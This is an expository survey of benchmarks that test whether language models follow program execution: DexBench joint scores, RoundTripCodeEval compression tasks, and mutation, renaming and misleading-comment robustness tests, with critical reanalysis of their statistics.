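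When both scores are close to 100%, comparing the numbers of errors is more informative than comparing the scores, because the gap in percentage points must be small. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.1% on Gao and colleagues' pooled measure, so its gap can't have been more than 3.8 points. A model that misses 5 of 500 outputs and 20 of 500 inputs has a gap of 3 points, but it fails four times as often at finding inputs as at predicting outputs.

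## Requiring both directions on the same program

Separate scores don't show whether a model succeeds in both directions on the same programs. A model that scores 60% in each direction might solve anywhere from 20% to 60% of the programs in both. A joint score counts a program as solved only when the model gets both questions about it right. Hasanov and colleagues built their benchmark, DexBench (April 2026), around such a score.

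### Follow one run, then change it

Each of DexBench's 445 items contains two questions about the same program and input. For the forward question, the model must predict which lines of the program run on that input. For the backward question, the model is given a branch that the run missed and must change the input so that the program reaches it. Unlike CRUXEval's questions, neither is about the program's return value.

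One item uses this CRUXEval function, shown here with one variable renamed and without the test code around it:

```
1  def f(text, value):
2      letters = list(text)
3      if letters.count(value) % 2 == 0:
4          while value in letters:
5              letters.remove(value)
6      else:
7          letters.clear()
8      return "".join(letters)
```

The input is the text "abbkebaniuuwrzvr" and the value "m". The text contains no m, and 0 is an even number, so the run reaches the loop on line 4. The loop has nothing to remove, so line 5 never runs. The correct forward answer is lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. (Line 1 counts because Python executes a `def` line when it defines the function.)

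For the backward question, the model must choose a value that makes line 5 run. With the same text, the value has to be a letter that occurs an even number of times, so "a", "u" and "r" all work. Claude Sonnet 4 stated this condition correctly but counted four b's where there are three and chose "b", which makes line 7 run instead.

Hasanov and colleagues took 298 programs from CRUXEval, 100 from HumanEval and 47 from PythonSaga, a collection with more nesting and recursion. They kept a program only if it had a condition or a loop and a test input that left some lines unexecuted. They chose the missed branch with the most lines as the target of the backward question. This branch was often easier to reach than a smaller one. On a subset of the CRUXEval programs, GPT-5 Mini reached the largest missed branch 85.7% of the time and the smallest 76.2%.

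The table shows pass@1 scores on the 298 CRUXEval programs, as percentages. The "if unrelated" column, which is not from the paper, is the product of each model's two published scores. This is the joint score that would be expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other.

| Model | Forward | Backward | Joint, if unrelated | Joint, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
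| Grok-4 Reasoning | 85.6 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 72.1 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 57.7 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.9 | 41.3 | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.2 | 43.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.1 | 50.7 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8 | 49.3 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Magistral Small | 27.2 | 18.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
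| Nemotron Nano | 3.0 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jamba Reasoning 3B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of these models was among the strongest by December 2026.

The two smallest models got no forward question right but still reached the target branch on about one program in ten. A forward answer must be exactly the right set of lines, so one extra or missing line makes it wrong, while any input that reaches the branch passes the backward question. A model can sometimes reach a branch just by making a plausible change to the input, so this result doesn't mean that the small models can reason backward but not forward. Hasanov and colleagues also gave partial credit for forward answers, dividing the number of lines in both the predicted and actual sets by the number in either. With this scoring, the larger open models came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5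 Mini.

### What the joint score adds

Hasanov and colleagues conclude that strong performance in one direction does not translate into success in both, and that the joint score is a more robust test of whether a model understands execution. But a joint score cannot exceed the lower of the two separate scores and is nearly always below both. Someone who answers 92% of spelling questions and 94% of sums correctly will get both right in about 86% of random pairs, and that drop isn't evidence of inconsistency.

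Write F for a model's forward score, B for its backward score and J for its joint score. For each program, let f be 1 if the forward answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define b in the same way for the backward answer. Then

J = F × B + Cov(f, b)

The covariance is the only information that J adds to F and B. It is positive if the model's successes in the two directions tend to occur on the same programs, negative if they tend to occur on different ones, and zero if they are unrelated.

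On the CRUXEval programs, this addition is tiny. The product of the forward and backward scores is within 2.4 points of the observed joint score for all 13 models. Qwen2.5-32B's joint score is 1.6 points below the product, but the standard error from chance is about 1.4 points. On PythonSaga, the product and the joint score differ by at most about a point. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 59.6% forward and 91.5% backward, which gives a product of 54.5%. Its joint score was 55.3%.

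So whether a model followed a program's run correctly barely predicts whether it can redirect that run. This resembles the near-zero correlation between the two directions across CRUXEval's items. The two separate scores therefore determine the joint score almost exactly. If both answers mainly depended on one thing, such as whether the model had interpreted the program correctly, successes would cluster on the same programs and the joint score would be closer to the lower of the two separate scores.

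Comparing the joint score with the product of the two separate scores is not a sensitive check for the best models, though. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.9% forward and 94.3% backward, so its joint score had to be between 86.2% and 91.9%, however its successes overlapped. Its failures are more informative. The percentages imply that it failed 24 programs forward and 17 backward, including 4 that it failed both ways, where unrelated failures would give about 1.4. Four programs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that some programs are hard for it in both directions.

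Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest exception to independence. On the HumanEval programs, it scored 50% forward and 69% backward. If the two results were independent, its joint score would be about 34.5%, but it was 41%. It failed 22 of the 100 programs in both directions, compared with an expected 15.5. This overlap may be due more to missing answers than to a lack of understanding. Across the whole benchmark, Hasanov and colleagues counted 90 forward and 81 backward questions for which Gemini returned an empty or incomplete answer. If the same programs tended to cause this in both directions, the failures would overlap even if Gemini had understood the code.

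### Why the two answers fail separately

One reason for the near-independence is that the backward question can depend on facts the original run never uses. Another CRUXEval program splits a text into lines and stops at the first empty one. The original input is a single line, so predicting which lines of code run is easy. To trigger the stop, Claude Sonnet 4 proposed an "A" followed by one line break. It predicted that Python's `splitlines` would return "A" and then an empty line, but the method returns only "A". Two line breaks after the "A" would have produced the empty line.

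Another reason is that many forward failures have little to do with following the run. Hasanov and colleagues read the failed answers of the four commercial models and sorted the errors into ten types. Listing lines that cannot execute accounted for 79 of Grok-4's 88 forward errors and 46 of Claude's 83. Line 6 in the function above is an example, because a bare `else:` contains no instruction. Listing it breaks a convention of coverage tools, which is a very different mistake from taking the wrong branch. GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 scored consistently high when given a worked example and a list of possible answers to choose from.

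Backward failures were often just as uninformative. Of GPT-5 Mini's 77 backward errors, 33 were empty or incomplete answers and 39 were inputs in the wrong format, such as a list where the function expected separate values. Only two involved getting a calculation, the control flow or the behaviour of a built-in function wrong, compared with 10 of Claude's 23 backward errors.

Giving the models less information made the backward task easier. When Hasanov and colleagues removed the original input and asked for any input that reaches the branch, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 81.2% to 89.3% on the CRUXEval programs, from 77% to 93% on HumanEval and from 83.0% to 87.2% on PythonSaga. Grok-4 also improved on average. The researchers believe the original task is harder because it requires reasoning about how a particular change to the input affects the run.

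That may be part of it, but the grader doesn't require the new input to resemble the original, so any answer that passes without the original input would also pass with it. The instruction to alter the original may just lead models to choose harder inputs. In the example with the letters, Claude kept the 16-letter text and miscounted it, although the text "aa" with the value "a" would have worked without any real counting.

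Among the open models, neither size nor training for reasoning reliably helped. Qwen2.5-32B had a higher joint score than the 72B version on the CRUXEval and HumanEval programs, and Mistral Small beat Magistral Small, its reasoning counterpart, by 13.4% to 3.0% on CRUXEval. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, beat Qwen2.5-32B by 13% to 8% on HumanEval with one attempt, and the commercial reasoning models did far better than all of these open models. Hasanov and colleagues' inference that reasoning training does not generalise to program execution therefore seems too strong.

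### What an inconsistency would look like

Two answers are inconsistent if they can't both follow from one reading of the program, as with GPT-4's answers about the function with the two `rstrip` lines. A joint score doesn't detect this inconsistency. A model that lists a bare `else:` as executed and then finds a correct new input fails the item, even though its answers don't meaningfully contradict each other.

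*Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) gets closer by scoring questions that depend on one another. For example, predicting the program state after a statement requires predicting whether the statement ran. Its Incremental Consistency score gives full credit if all the answers about a run are right, partial credit if only the earlier ones are right, and none if the model gets a later question right after missing one it depends on.

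A tester could also check a model against its own answers. The tester would ask for an input that makes the program return y, then start a new session and ask what the program returns for the proposed input. Any prediction other than y conflicts with the first answer, whether or not the proposed input was correct. Repeating both questions a few times would help distinguish a real conflict from a random error.

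Requiring both directions tests round-trip consistency, the principle that an operation followed by its inverse should lead back to the starting point. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) extends this to tasks such as translation and code editing. It has the tested model carry out each task and its inverse, and measures how well the content is preserved over several steps.

A round trip can succeed even though both steps are wrong. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on generating code for chip design, gives the example of one model that turns a request for a multiplier into code for an adder, and another that describes the adder code as a multiplier, so the original request comes back. GPT-4's misreading of `removeprefix`, described in the previous section, could pass the same way, because the function as GPT-4 misread it would turn the proposed input into the required output. A round-trip test therefore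 also needs to check that each step is correct.

### RoundTripCodeEval and its four tasks

Maveli and colleagues do check each step in RoundTripCodeEval, which they released in January 2026. The programs are encoders and decoders for lossless compression. An encoder turns a text x into a compressed form, and a decoder restores the text exactly:

dec(enc(x)) = x

They chose four well-known algorithms:

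- Run-length encoding replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count.
- LZW replaces repeated pieces of text with numbers from a dictionary that it builds along the way.
- Huffman coding gives common characters short patterns of bits and rare characters long ones.
- Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1.

For each algorithm, the model sees either the encoder or the decoder and has to run it or invert it. Maveli and colleagues name the tasks after the data the model produces, so their "input prediction" includes running a decoder, which is output prediction in the sense used so far.

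| Code shown | Model receives | Model must give | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| encoder | text | compressed form | run the code |
| encoder | compressed form | text | invert the code |
| decoder | compressed form | text | run the code |
| decoder | text | compressed form | invert the code |

Their illustration is the text "aaabbbcc". With shorter names, the run-length encoder is:

```python
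def encode(text):
    if not text:
        return []
    runs = []
    previous = text[0]
    count = 1
    for c in text[1:]:
        if c == previous:
            count += 1
        else:
            runs.append((previous, count))
            previous = c
            count = 1
    runs.append((previous, count))
    return runs
```

To run it, a model starts with `previous` as "a" and `count` as 1. The next two a's raise the count to 3. The first b is different, so the function stores `("a", 3)` and resets the count to 1. The first c makes it store `("b", 3)`. After the loop ends, the last line stores `("c", 2)`, so the result is `[("a", 3), ("b", 3), ("c", 2)]`.

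To invert the encoder, the model receives that list and has to find the text. The only correct answer is three a's, then three b's, then two c's. The model can work this out from what the pairs mean, without reversing the loop step by step.

The decoder repeats each character the given number of times and joins the results. Its inverse isn't unique, because `[("a", 1), ("a", 2), ("b", 3), ("c", 2)]` also decodes to "aaabbbcc". Even without counts of zero, 32 lists decode to that string. The benchmark accepts only the one that the encoder would produce, so a model could give a valid preimage and still be marked wrong. The task is fair only if it is clear that the answer should be the standard encoding.

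### What the compression scores show

The main results cover 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters, and no frontier model. The texts include patterned strings, server logs, configuration files and small tables. This table shows the pass@5 scores of QwQ-32B, the strongest model tested. Each cell gives its score before fine-tuning, then its score after, at a temperature of 0.2.

| Algorithm | Encode by running the encoder | Encode by inverting the decoder | Decode by running the decoder | Decode by inverting the encoder |
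|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 / 80.0 | 66.8 / 86.0 | 53.2 / 76.5 | 61.2 / 86.0 |
| LZW | 18.0 / 87.5 | 18.7 / 87.5 | 12.6 / 62.5 | 15.4 / 62.5 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 / 78.6 | 41.6 / 84.6 | 2.3 / 30.8 | 2.9 / 23.1 |
| Huffman | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 35.0 | 11.1 / 50.0 |

None of the 15 models produced a correct Huffman encoding by running the encoder. Only Phi-3.5-mini produced any by inverting the decoder, and it succeeded on just 0.4% of the texts. Maveli and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's hierarchical structure, which requires the encoder to build a tree from the character frequencies before it can assign any bit patterns. Decoding is easier because the compressed form includes a table of these patterns.

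The zeros may also come from a mismatch between the format the models used and the one the grader expected. Maveli and colleagues measured how similar the wrong answers were to the right ones, character by character, and QwQ-32B's Huffman encodings scored 0.00%. A wrong answer in the right format would normally share at least some brackets, commas and digits with the correct one.

QwQ-32B did better at inverting code than at running it in every comparison where it scored above zero. This would be surprising if it worked out the inverse from the code, so it more likely recognised the algorithm and used what it already knew. The prompt for run-length encoding labels the output an "RLE-compressed string", so a model that knows the method can compress the text without reading the decoder. These results suggest that the inversion tasks allow this kind of recall, although Maveli and colleagues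 argue that the tasks rule it out. Some weaker models depended much more on the code they saw. DeepSeek Coder 33B's run-length encoding score fell from 9.6% when it ran the encoder to 0.8% when it had to invert the decoder.

The paper is inconsistent about which direction is easier. The caption of its main results table describes encoding as easier for most models, but the main text explains that encoding requires exact bookkeeping, while decoding lets models use regularities in the compressed data to get closer to the correct text, even when their answers aren't exactly right. The pass@5 scores don't support a general rule. When models ran the code they were shown, encoding scored higher in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and algorithm, decoding scored higher in slightly fewer, and about a third were ties, mostly with both scores at zero. Which direction is easier depends more on the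 algorithm. Decoding never scored lower than encoding with Huffman coding, while the strongest models scored much higher on encoding with arithmetic coding.

Part of encoding's advantage over decoding in arithmetic coding may come from the grading. The scoring rule that Maveli and colleagues give for their revision experiments accepts any number within 0.001 of the correct one. In the text "QWERTYUIOP", the ten letters are all different, and the algorithm divides the range of possible numbers equally among them and an end marker. Each letter therefore narrows the range to an eleventh of its previous width. After three letters, the range is about 0.00075 wide (1/11³), so a model could ignore the remaining seven and still give an accepted answer. If the same rule applied to the main results, "exact match" was very lenient for encoding, while decoding still required the full text.

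The printed prompts for run-length decoding could have lowered the decoding scores. They require the answer to match the output format, which they describe as a list of characters and counts. But the correct answer in both decoding tasks is the original text, so a model that followed the instruction literally would fail.

Maveli and colleagues describe a final check of whether the text comes back unchanged after the whole round trip, but they publish separate scores for the four tasks and no combined score, which can't be calculated from the separate ones. On single attempts, for example, QwQ-32B ran the run-length encoder correctly 32.0% of the time and the decoder 26.1% of the time. If a text counted as solved only when the model got both right, its joint score could be anywhere from 0% to 26.1%.

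### Fine-tuning and revision

To see whether training helps, Maveli and colleagues recorded execution traces of programs, had a language model turn them into step-by-step explanations, and fine-tuned QwQ-32B on the explanations. Scores rose by about 70 points on LZW encoding and about 22 on run-length encoding, but stayed at zero on Huffman encoding. The paper's abstract calls the improvements modest, which is hard to reconcile with the LZW gain.

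The test sets used after fine-tuning appear to be very small. For arithmetic coding at a temperature of 0.2, three of the four scores are 30.77%, 23.08% and 84.62%, which match 4, 3 and 11 correct out of 13. The fourth, 78.57%, matches 11 out of 14. The 95% confidence interval for 4 correct out of 13 is about 13% to 58%. The LZW scores at that temperature could have come from a set of only eight texts or from a larger one. The run-length set was probably larger, with around 50 texts.

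The scores before and after fine-tuning may not be comparable either, because the original tests used up to 250 texts per task. Maveli and colleagues discarded traces longer than 3,000 lines and limited training examples to 2,048 tokens. If they selected the test texts in a similar way, the fine-tuned model was tested on shorter, easier texts. The large gains on LZW are probably partly real, but their size is very uncertain.

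Maveli and colleagues also had QwQ-32B criticise and revise its answers to arithmetic coding questions over two rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which they take as a sign that the model can fix shallow mistakes but not deeper misunderstandings. However, their program checked each draft against the correct answer and stopped as soon as one matched. The model could never change a correct answer into a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. Without the answer key, the model would have to decide when to stop, and some of the gain might disappear.

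## Checking whether correct answers come from following the code

A model can predict a program's output correctly without following the code. The same question may have been in its training data, or it may have recognised a familiar function or guessed from the names and comments. An evaluator can test for this by changing the program, either in ways that preserve its behaviour or in ways that alter its output, then asking again and checking whether the model's answer still matches the output.

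Editing a program so that its output changes is a better test for memorised answers than renaming its variables. Renaming leaves the correct answer the same, so a model that remembers the answer can still get the item right.

### Renaming variables

The names in a program usually don't affect what it returns, but they often reveal what it is for. Gu and colleagues tested Code Llama 34B on a version of CRUXEval with anonymised names. The model's input-prediction score rose from 46.5% to 48.0%, and its output-prediction score fell from 41.1% to 39.1%.

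With a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score, the fall of 2.0 points would be significant if the two versions' results on individual items had a correlation of about 0.77 or more. The rise of 1.5 points would require a correlation of about 0.87 or more. Whether or not these changes are significant, removing the names did little to lower the model's scores.

But CRUXEval is a weak test of reliance on names because all its functions are already called `f`. Lam and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CRUXEval and on LiveCodeBench, whose 479 output questions come from 85 solutions that people submitted to the contest website LeetCode, with names like `minimumCost`. Replacing the names with ones like `f` and `Var_1` lowered the average output score of 17 models answering directly by 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench fell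 from 73.8% to 57.1%.

A name can also mislead a model. Gu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 misread the `removeprefix` function from an earlier section because the parameter called `prefix` actually holds the text to be shortened. Renaming the parameters would be a simple way to check.

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both released in late 2025. They renamed variables to random strings, changing `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, for example. GPT-5.2 scored 86.0% on the original CRUXEval programs and 87.0% on the renamed ones. On LiveCodeBench, its score rose from 97.1% to 98.5%, and the score of the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder 7B rose from 62.6% to 76.6%.

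The higher score with random names more likely comes from the scoring method than from the names making programs so much easier to follow. The researchers created up to two renamed versions of each program and seem to have counted the program as solved if the model got either one right. Having two chances would raise the score even if names had no effect.

The small change in GPT-5.2's CRUXEval score also combines larger changes in opposite directions. The model solved 3.6% of the programs only after renaming, which implies that it solved 2.6% only before. Some of these results would have changed even without renaming. When Lam and colleagues asked their models the same question three times, the answers were a mix of right and wrong in about 4% of cases. To measure the effect of renaming, an evaluator should therefore also ask the original question twice and see how often the result changes.

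Gemini 3's score fell from 76.8% to 66.2% on CRUXEval and from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench. Its CRUXEval failures seem too random to be explained by heavy reliance on names, and could come from lost replies or some other technical problem. Gemini solved 51.8% of the programs in both forms, close to the 50.8% expected if its successes on the two forms were completely unrelated. Even a model that relied on names should do better on easy programs than on hard ones in both forms, which would make its successes overlap more than that.

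### Changing what the program does

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) edited programs slightly so that their outputs changed. The technique comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in their code to see whether their tests catch them.

For each program and input, they tried every possible single edit of a few types, such as `+` to `-`, `<` to `<=`, `and` to `or`, `continue` to `break`, or 1 to 0. They kept the edited programs, called mutants, that ran without an error and returned a different output. From these they chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's. This avoids mutants that are much easier, such as those that return on the second line.

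One of their programs, with some variables renamed, copies part of a list:

```python
def slice(items, start, end):
    kept = []
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
            kept.append(items[i])
    return kept
```

For the list `[10, 20, 30, 40, 50]` with `start` at 2 and `end` at 5, it returns `[30, 40, 50]`. The mutant has `i > start` instead of `i >= start`, so it skips position 2 and returns `[40, 50]`. A model that answers `[30, 40, 50]` for the mutant has given the right answer to a program it wasn't shown. Yang and colleagues call this reversion, and they measure four things:

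- **Original correctness:** given the original program, the model predicts the original's output.
- **Original reversion:** given the original program, it predicts the mutant's output.
- **Mutation correctness:** given the mutant, it predicts the mutant's output.
- **Mutation reversion:** given the mutant, it predicts the original's output.

They left out programs that return True or False when calculating reversion, because any wrong answer to such a question would count as one.

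Original reversion works as a control. A model that mixes up `>` and `>=` should make the mistake about equally often on both versions. If it makes the mistake mostly on the mutant, it is biased towards the original.

The researchers compared two collections of programs. One has 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, which GPT-4o wrote. The other has 100 programs sampled at random from a small language of list operations and translated into Python, with names like `f1` and `a2`. These random programs have no particular purpose, so a model is very unlikely to have seen them. The table shows results for five of the ten models, as percentages.

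| Model | Common: original correct | Common: mutant correct | Common: original reversion | Common: mutation reversion | Random: original correct | Random: mutant correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 2.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
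| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek Coder 33B does very well on the common functions, but when an edit changes what a function does, the model gives the original function's answer more often than the correct one. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B makes far fewer mistakes on these edited functions, or mutants, but nearly all of its mistakes are reversions to the original's answer. On the random programs, the mutants are no harder than the originals, and every model's reversion rates are below 8%, so the edits themselves don't seem to make programs harder.

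A model can revert without having memorised a particular program. GPT-4o wrote the common functions for the study, so their exact code was probably not in the other models' training data, although most implementations of binary search look much alike. The models more likely remembered what functions of that kind normally do.

They may also have relied on the name. The mutant is still called `slice`, though the name no longer quite fits, while the random programs have names that reveal nothing. An evaluator could separate the influence of the name from that of the code's shape by giving the mutants uninformative names too. If reversion persisted, the shape of the code would have to be the cause.

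DeepSeek Coder's problem got worse as programs got longer. On common functions of around 15 lines, it scored 80 points lower on the mutants than on the originals and reverted 77% of the time. These results are consistent with the model following short programs reasonably well but relying on familiar patterns when there was more to track.

In a second experiment, the models saw both versions and had to answer about the one they were more confident about. The prompt didn't mention that one was a mutant. They chose the original between 79% and 99% of the time with the common functions, but only about half the time with the random programs. o3-mini chose the original common function 97.4% of the time, even though it could predict the mutants' outputs almost perfectly. A model can therefore recognise familiar code without relying on that familiarity to predict outputs.

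### Old problems and new ones

Models may also score well because of contamination, meaning that the test programs were in their training data. Mutants help to test this. Yang and colleagues collected LeetCode solutions from May to August 2023, before every tested model's training cutoff, and from August 2024 onwards, after all the cutoffs. All seven models without special training for reasoning did worse on the newer solutions, by 7.1 percentage points on average. DeepSeek Coder 33B had the largest drop, from 46.8% to 34.5%.

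The same seven models did about equally well on mutants of the older and newer problems, with an average difference of 0.4 points. DeepSeek Coder scored 24.0% on the old mutants and 25.5% on the new ones. If the newer problems were harder, their mutants should be harder too. The models' advantage on the older problems disappeared when the answers changed, which fits memorisation much better than a difference in difficulty.

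There are only 184 old and 190 new problems, so a single model's drop of 4 or 5 points means little. The seven drops also aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions. The overall pattern is still quite convincing.

Using new problems doesn't remove the influence of familiar code, though. GPT-4o scored 89.4% on the new originals but 79.6% on their mutants. Yang and colleagues suggest that people keep writing the same patterns, so a solution from 2024 can closely resemble one from 2022.

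Contamination can't easily explain the results of the reasoning models in the study. o3-mini answered 99.9% of the questions about LeetCode mutants correctly, both old and new, and it is hard to see how it could have memorised answers to programs the researchers had just created. The evidence is less clear for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that LiveCodeBench was public well before these models came out, so the models may have been trained on it.

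### Rewriting loops and conditions

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also made four semantics-preserving changes to the structure of the code:

- They turned comparisons around, so that `n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`.
- They swapped the two branches of an if-else statement and negated the condition.
- They replaced a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop.
- They moved the last one or two passes of a loop out of the loop and wrote them out after it, which is called unrolling.

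Unrolling appears to have sharply lowered scores. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%. The researchers conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of what programs do.

These drops probably come mostly from how the results were counted. A program without a suitable loop can't be unrolled, and the published rates seem to count such programs as failures. If only about 30% of the programs had an unrolled version, even a perfect model would score about 30%.

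The other models' scores support this explanation. Each of the nine models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.2, kept between 24% and 33% of its original LiveCodeBench score after unrolling, and between 25% and 32% of its CRUXEval score. Such a uniform loss would be expected if most of the programs had dropped out of the test. If unrolling had made the programs harder for the models, the weak ones should have lost a much larger share of their scores than the strong ones.

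A fair comparison would use only programs that allow the change and give the model the same number of attempts at each version. The number of attempts matters here because most of the models had up to five and were told after each one whether it was wrong.

Lam and colleagues found much smaller effects. They rewrote conditions in strange but equivalent ways, for example by wrapping a comparison in a small function that is called immediately, and the average output score fell by 1.6 points. Programs without conditions may have stayed unchanged, which would make the average drop smaller than the drop for rewritten programs. Adding code that never runs lowered the score by 6.5 points on average, so models had more trouble with irrelevant code than with awkward code.

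### Reading the reasoning behind correct answers

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also checked whether the models' explanations were right. People with strong programming backgrounds read the explanation for every correct LiveCodeBench answer, without knowing which model had written it. Three readers labeled each explanation independently, then resolved their disagreements. An explanation counted as sound only if it correctly described how the program gets from the input to the output.

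| Model | Correct answers (%) | Share of these with flawed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6 | 50.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2 | 44.7 |
| GraniteCode 8B | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

The 0.2% figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each represent a single answer. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 50% for models trained for code, but Qwen3-Coder's 3.0% falls below it.

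One of the flawed explanations concerns a function that joins the first letters of some words and checks whether the result equals a given string. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it compares "aa" with "a" and returns False. Mistral correctly answered False, but gave the wrong reason, that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". Because the function can only return True or False, bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer.

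The readers may have labelled some flawed reasoning as sound. On the same question, GraniteCode first answered True. When told that this was wrong, it answered False, the only option left, and explained that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an". The paper presents this as an example of sound reasoning. In another example it calls sound, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. It correctly answered 7 on its second attempt, but it listed only six numbers (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8). If the readers often missed errors like these, the true share of flawed reasoning is higher than the table shows, at least for the weaker models.

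A more basic problem with judging a model by its explanation is that several of the printed replies give the answer first, so the explanation can't have produced it. When GPT-5.2 was asked for the largest product of any group of the numbers −4, −5 and −4, it answered 80, then correctly explained that multiplying all three gives −80. The right answer is 20. A model may also give a sound explanation for a guess, or a flawed one for an answer it reached by a sound method it didn't describe.

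Asking a model to write its reasoning before its answer helps, but doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the written steps. Checking every step against a real execution trace wouldn't require human readers, but it also wouldn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

### Adding false comments

In CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues added misleading text to programs without changing what the programs return. Some of the text was general, describing loops or variables as having no effect, and appeared in either comments or print statements. In a separate test, they added one specific false hint, such as a comment giving the wrong return value. GPT-4o wrote the misleading text, and the researchers checked that it was false.

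The table shows the average change in output score across 17 models, in percentage points.

| Change to the program | CRUXEval, direct | LiveCodeBench, direct | CRUXEval, chain of thought | LiveCodeBench, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General false comments | −12.0 | −16.0 | −9.6 | −13.4 |
| False text in print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 | −12.4 | −18.3 |
| Wrong return value in a comment | −7.1 | −17.8 | −4.0 | −5.5 |
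| New names, rewritten conditions and dead code together | −13.2 | −15.5 | −8.4 | −14.5 |

Written reasoning helped most against comments that gave wrong return values, perhaps because working out the result can reveal that the comment is false. It didn't help against print statements. Lam and colleagues observed that models copied the printed messages into their reasoning and then treated them as facts about the program.

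One LiveCodeBench program finds the longest stretch of a list that goes up by 1, down by 1, up by 1 and so on. With its variables renamed and the false comment included, it is:

```python
def longest_zigzag(nums):
    best = -1
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        step = 1
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[j] - nums[j - 1] == step:
                best = max(best, j - i + 1)
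                step = -step
            else:
                break
    return best  # The return value is 3
```

The input is `[2, 3, 4, 3, 4]`. Starting from the first number, the list goes up by 1 twice, but the second step has to go down, so the inner loop stops with `best` at 2. Starting from the second number, the list goes from 3 up to 4, down to 3 and up to 4. All three steps match, so `best` rises to 4. No later start raises `best` further, so the function returns 4.

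Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out these steps correctly and reached a value of 4 for `best`. It then wrote that the final value was 3 and gave 3 as its answer. Without the comment, it answered 4. It never mentioned the comment in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would see an unexplained error.

On input prediction, average scores rose with the general false comments, by 2.2 points when models answered directly and by 0.3 with a chain of thought. Fourteen of the 17 models improved when answering directly. Lam and colleagues attribute this to comments that dismiss most of the code, which can lead a model to a valid input that avoids that code, as in the earlier example of GPT-4o and "HI~".

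That explanation rests mainly on a single example. An evaluator could test it by running the predicted inputs and checking whether they execute fewer lines when the comments are present. Specific hints did hurt input prediction. When a comment gave a wrong function call, scores fell by 12.6 points without a chain of thought and 7.9 with one.

People also use names and comments to understand code, and in ordinary software this usually works. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska note that renaming makes programs harder for people to understand too. A programmer who found a comment that contradicted the code might reasonably suspect a bug and ask which was right, but the benchmark doesn't allow that response. Without programmers' scores on the same changed programs, it is hard to know how much of the weakness is specific to models.

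Comments can't affect what the code returns, and Lam and colleagues tried telling three models to ignore them. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.1% on the clean LiveCodeBench programs and 70.2% with general false comments. With the instruction, it scored 82.1%, recovering about half of the loss. When it answered directly, the instruction made almost no difference.

### Models that pass one check and fail another

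Newer models do much better on most of these checks, but not all. At high reasoning, o3-mini almost never reverted on Yang and colleagues' mutants. In Lam and colleagues' tests at the same setting, it scored 100% on the clean LiveCodeBench programs but about 72% when a comment gave the wrong return value. At low reasoning, its score fell less, from 99.0% to about 79%.

o3-mini could clearly follow unfamiliar code, so the false comment probably affected which source it believed. Extra reasoning seems to have given it more opportunity to talk itself into the wrong answer.

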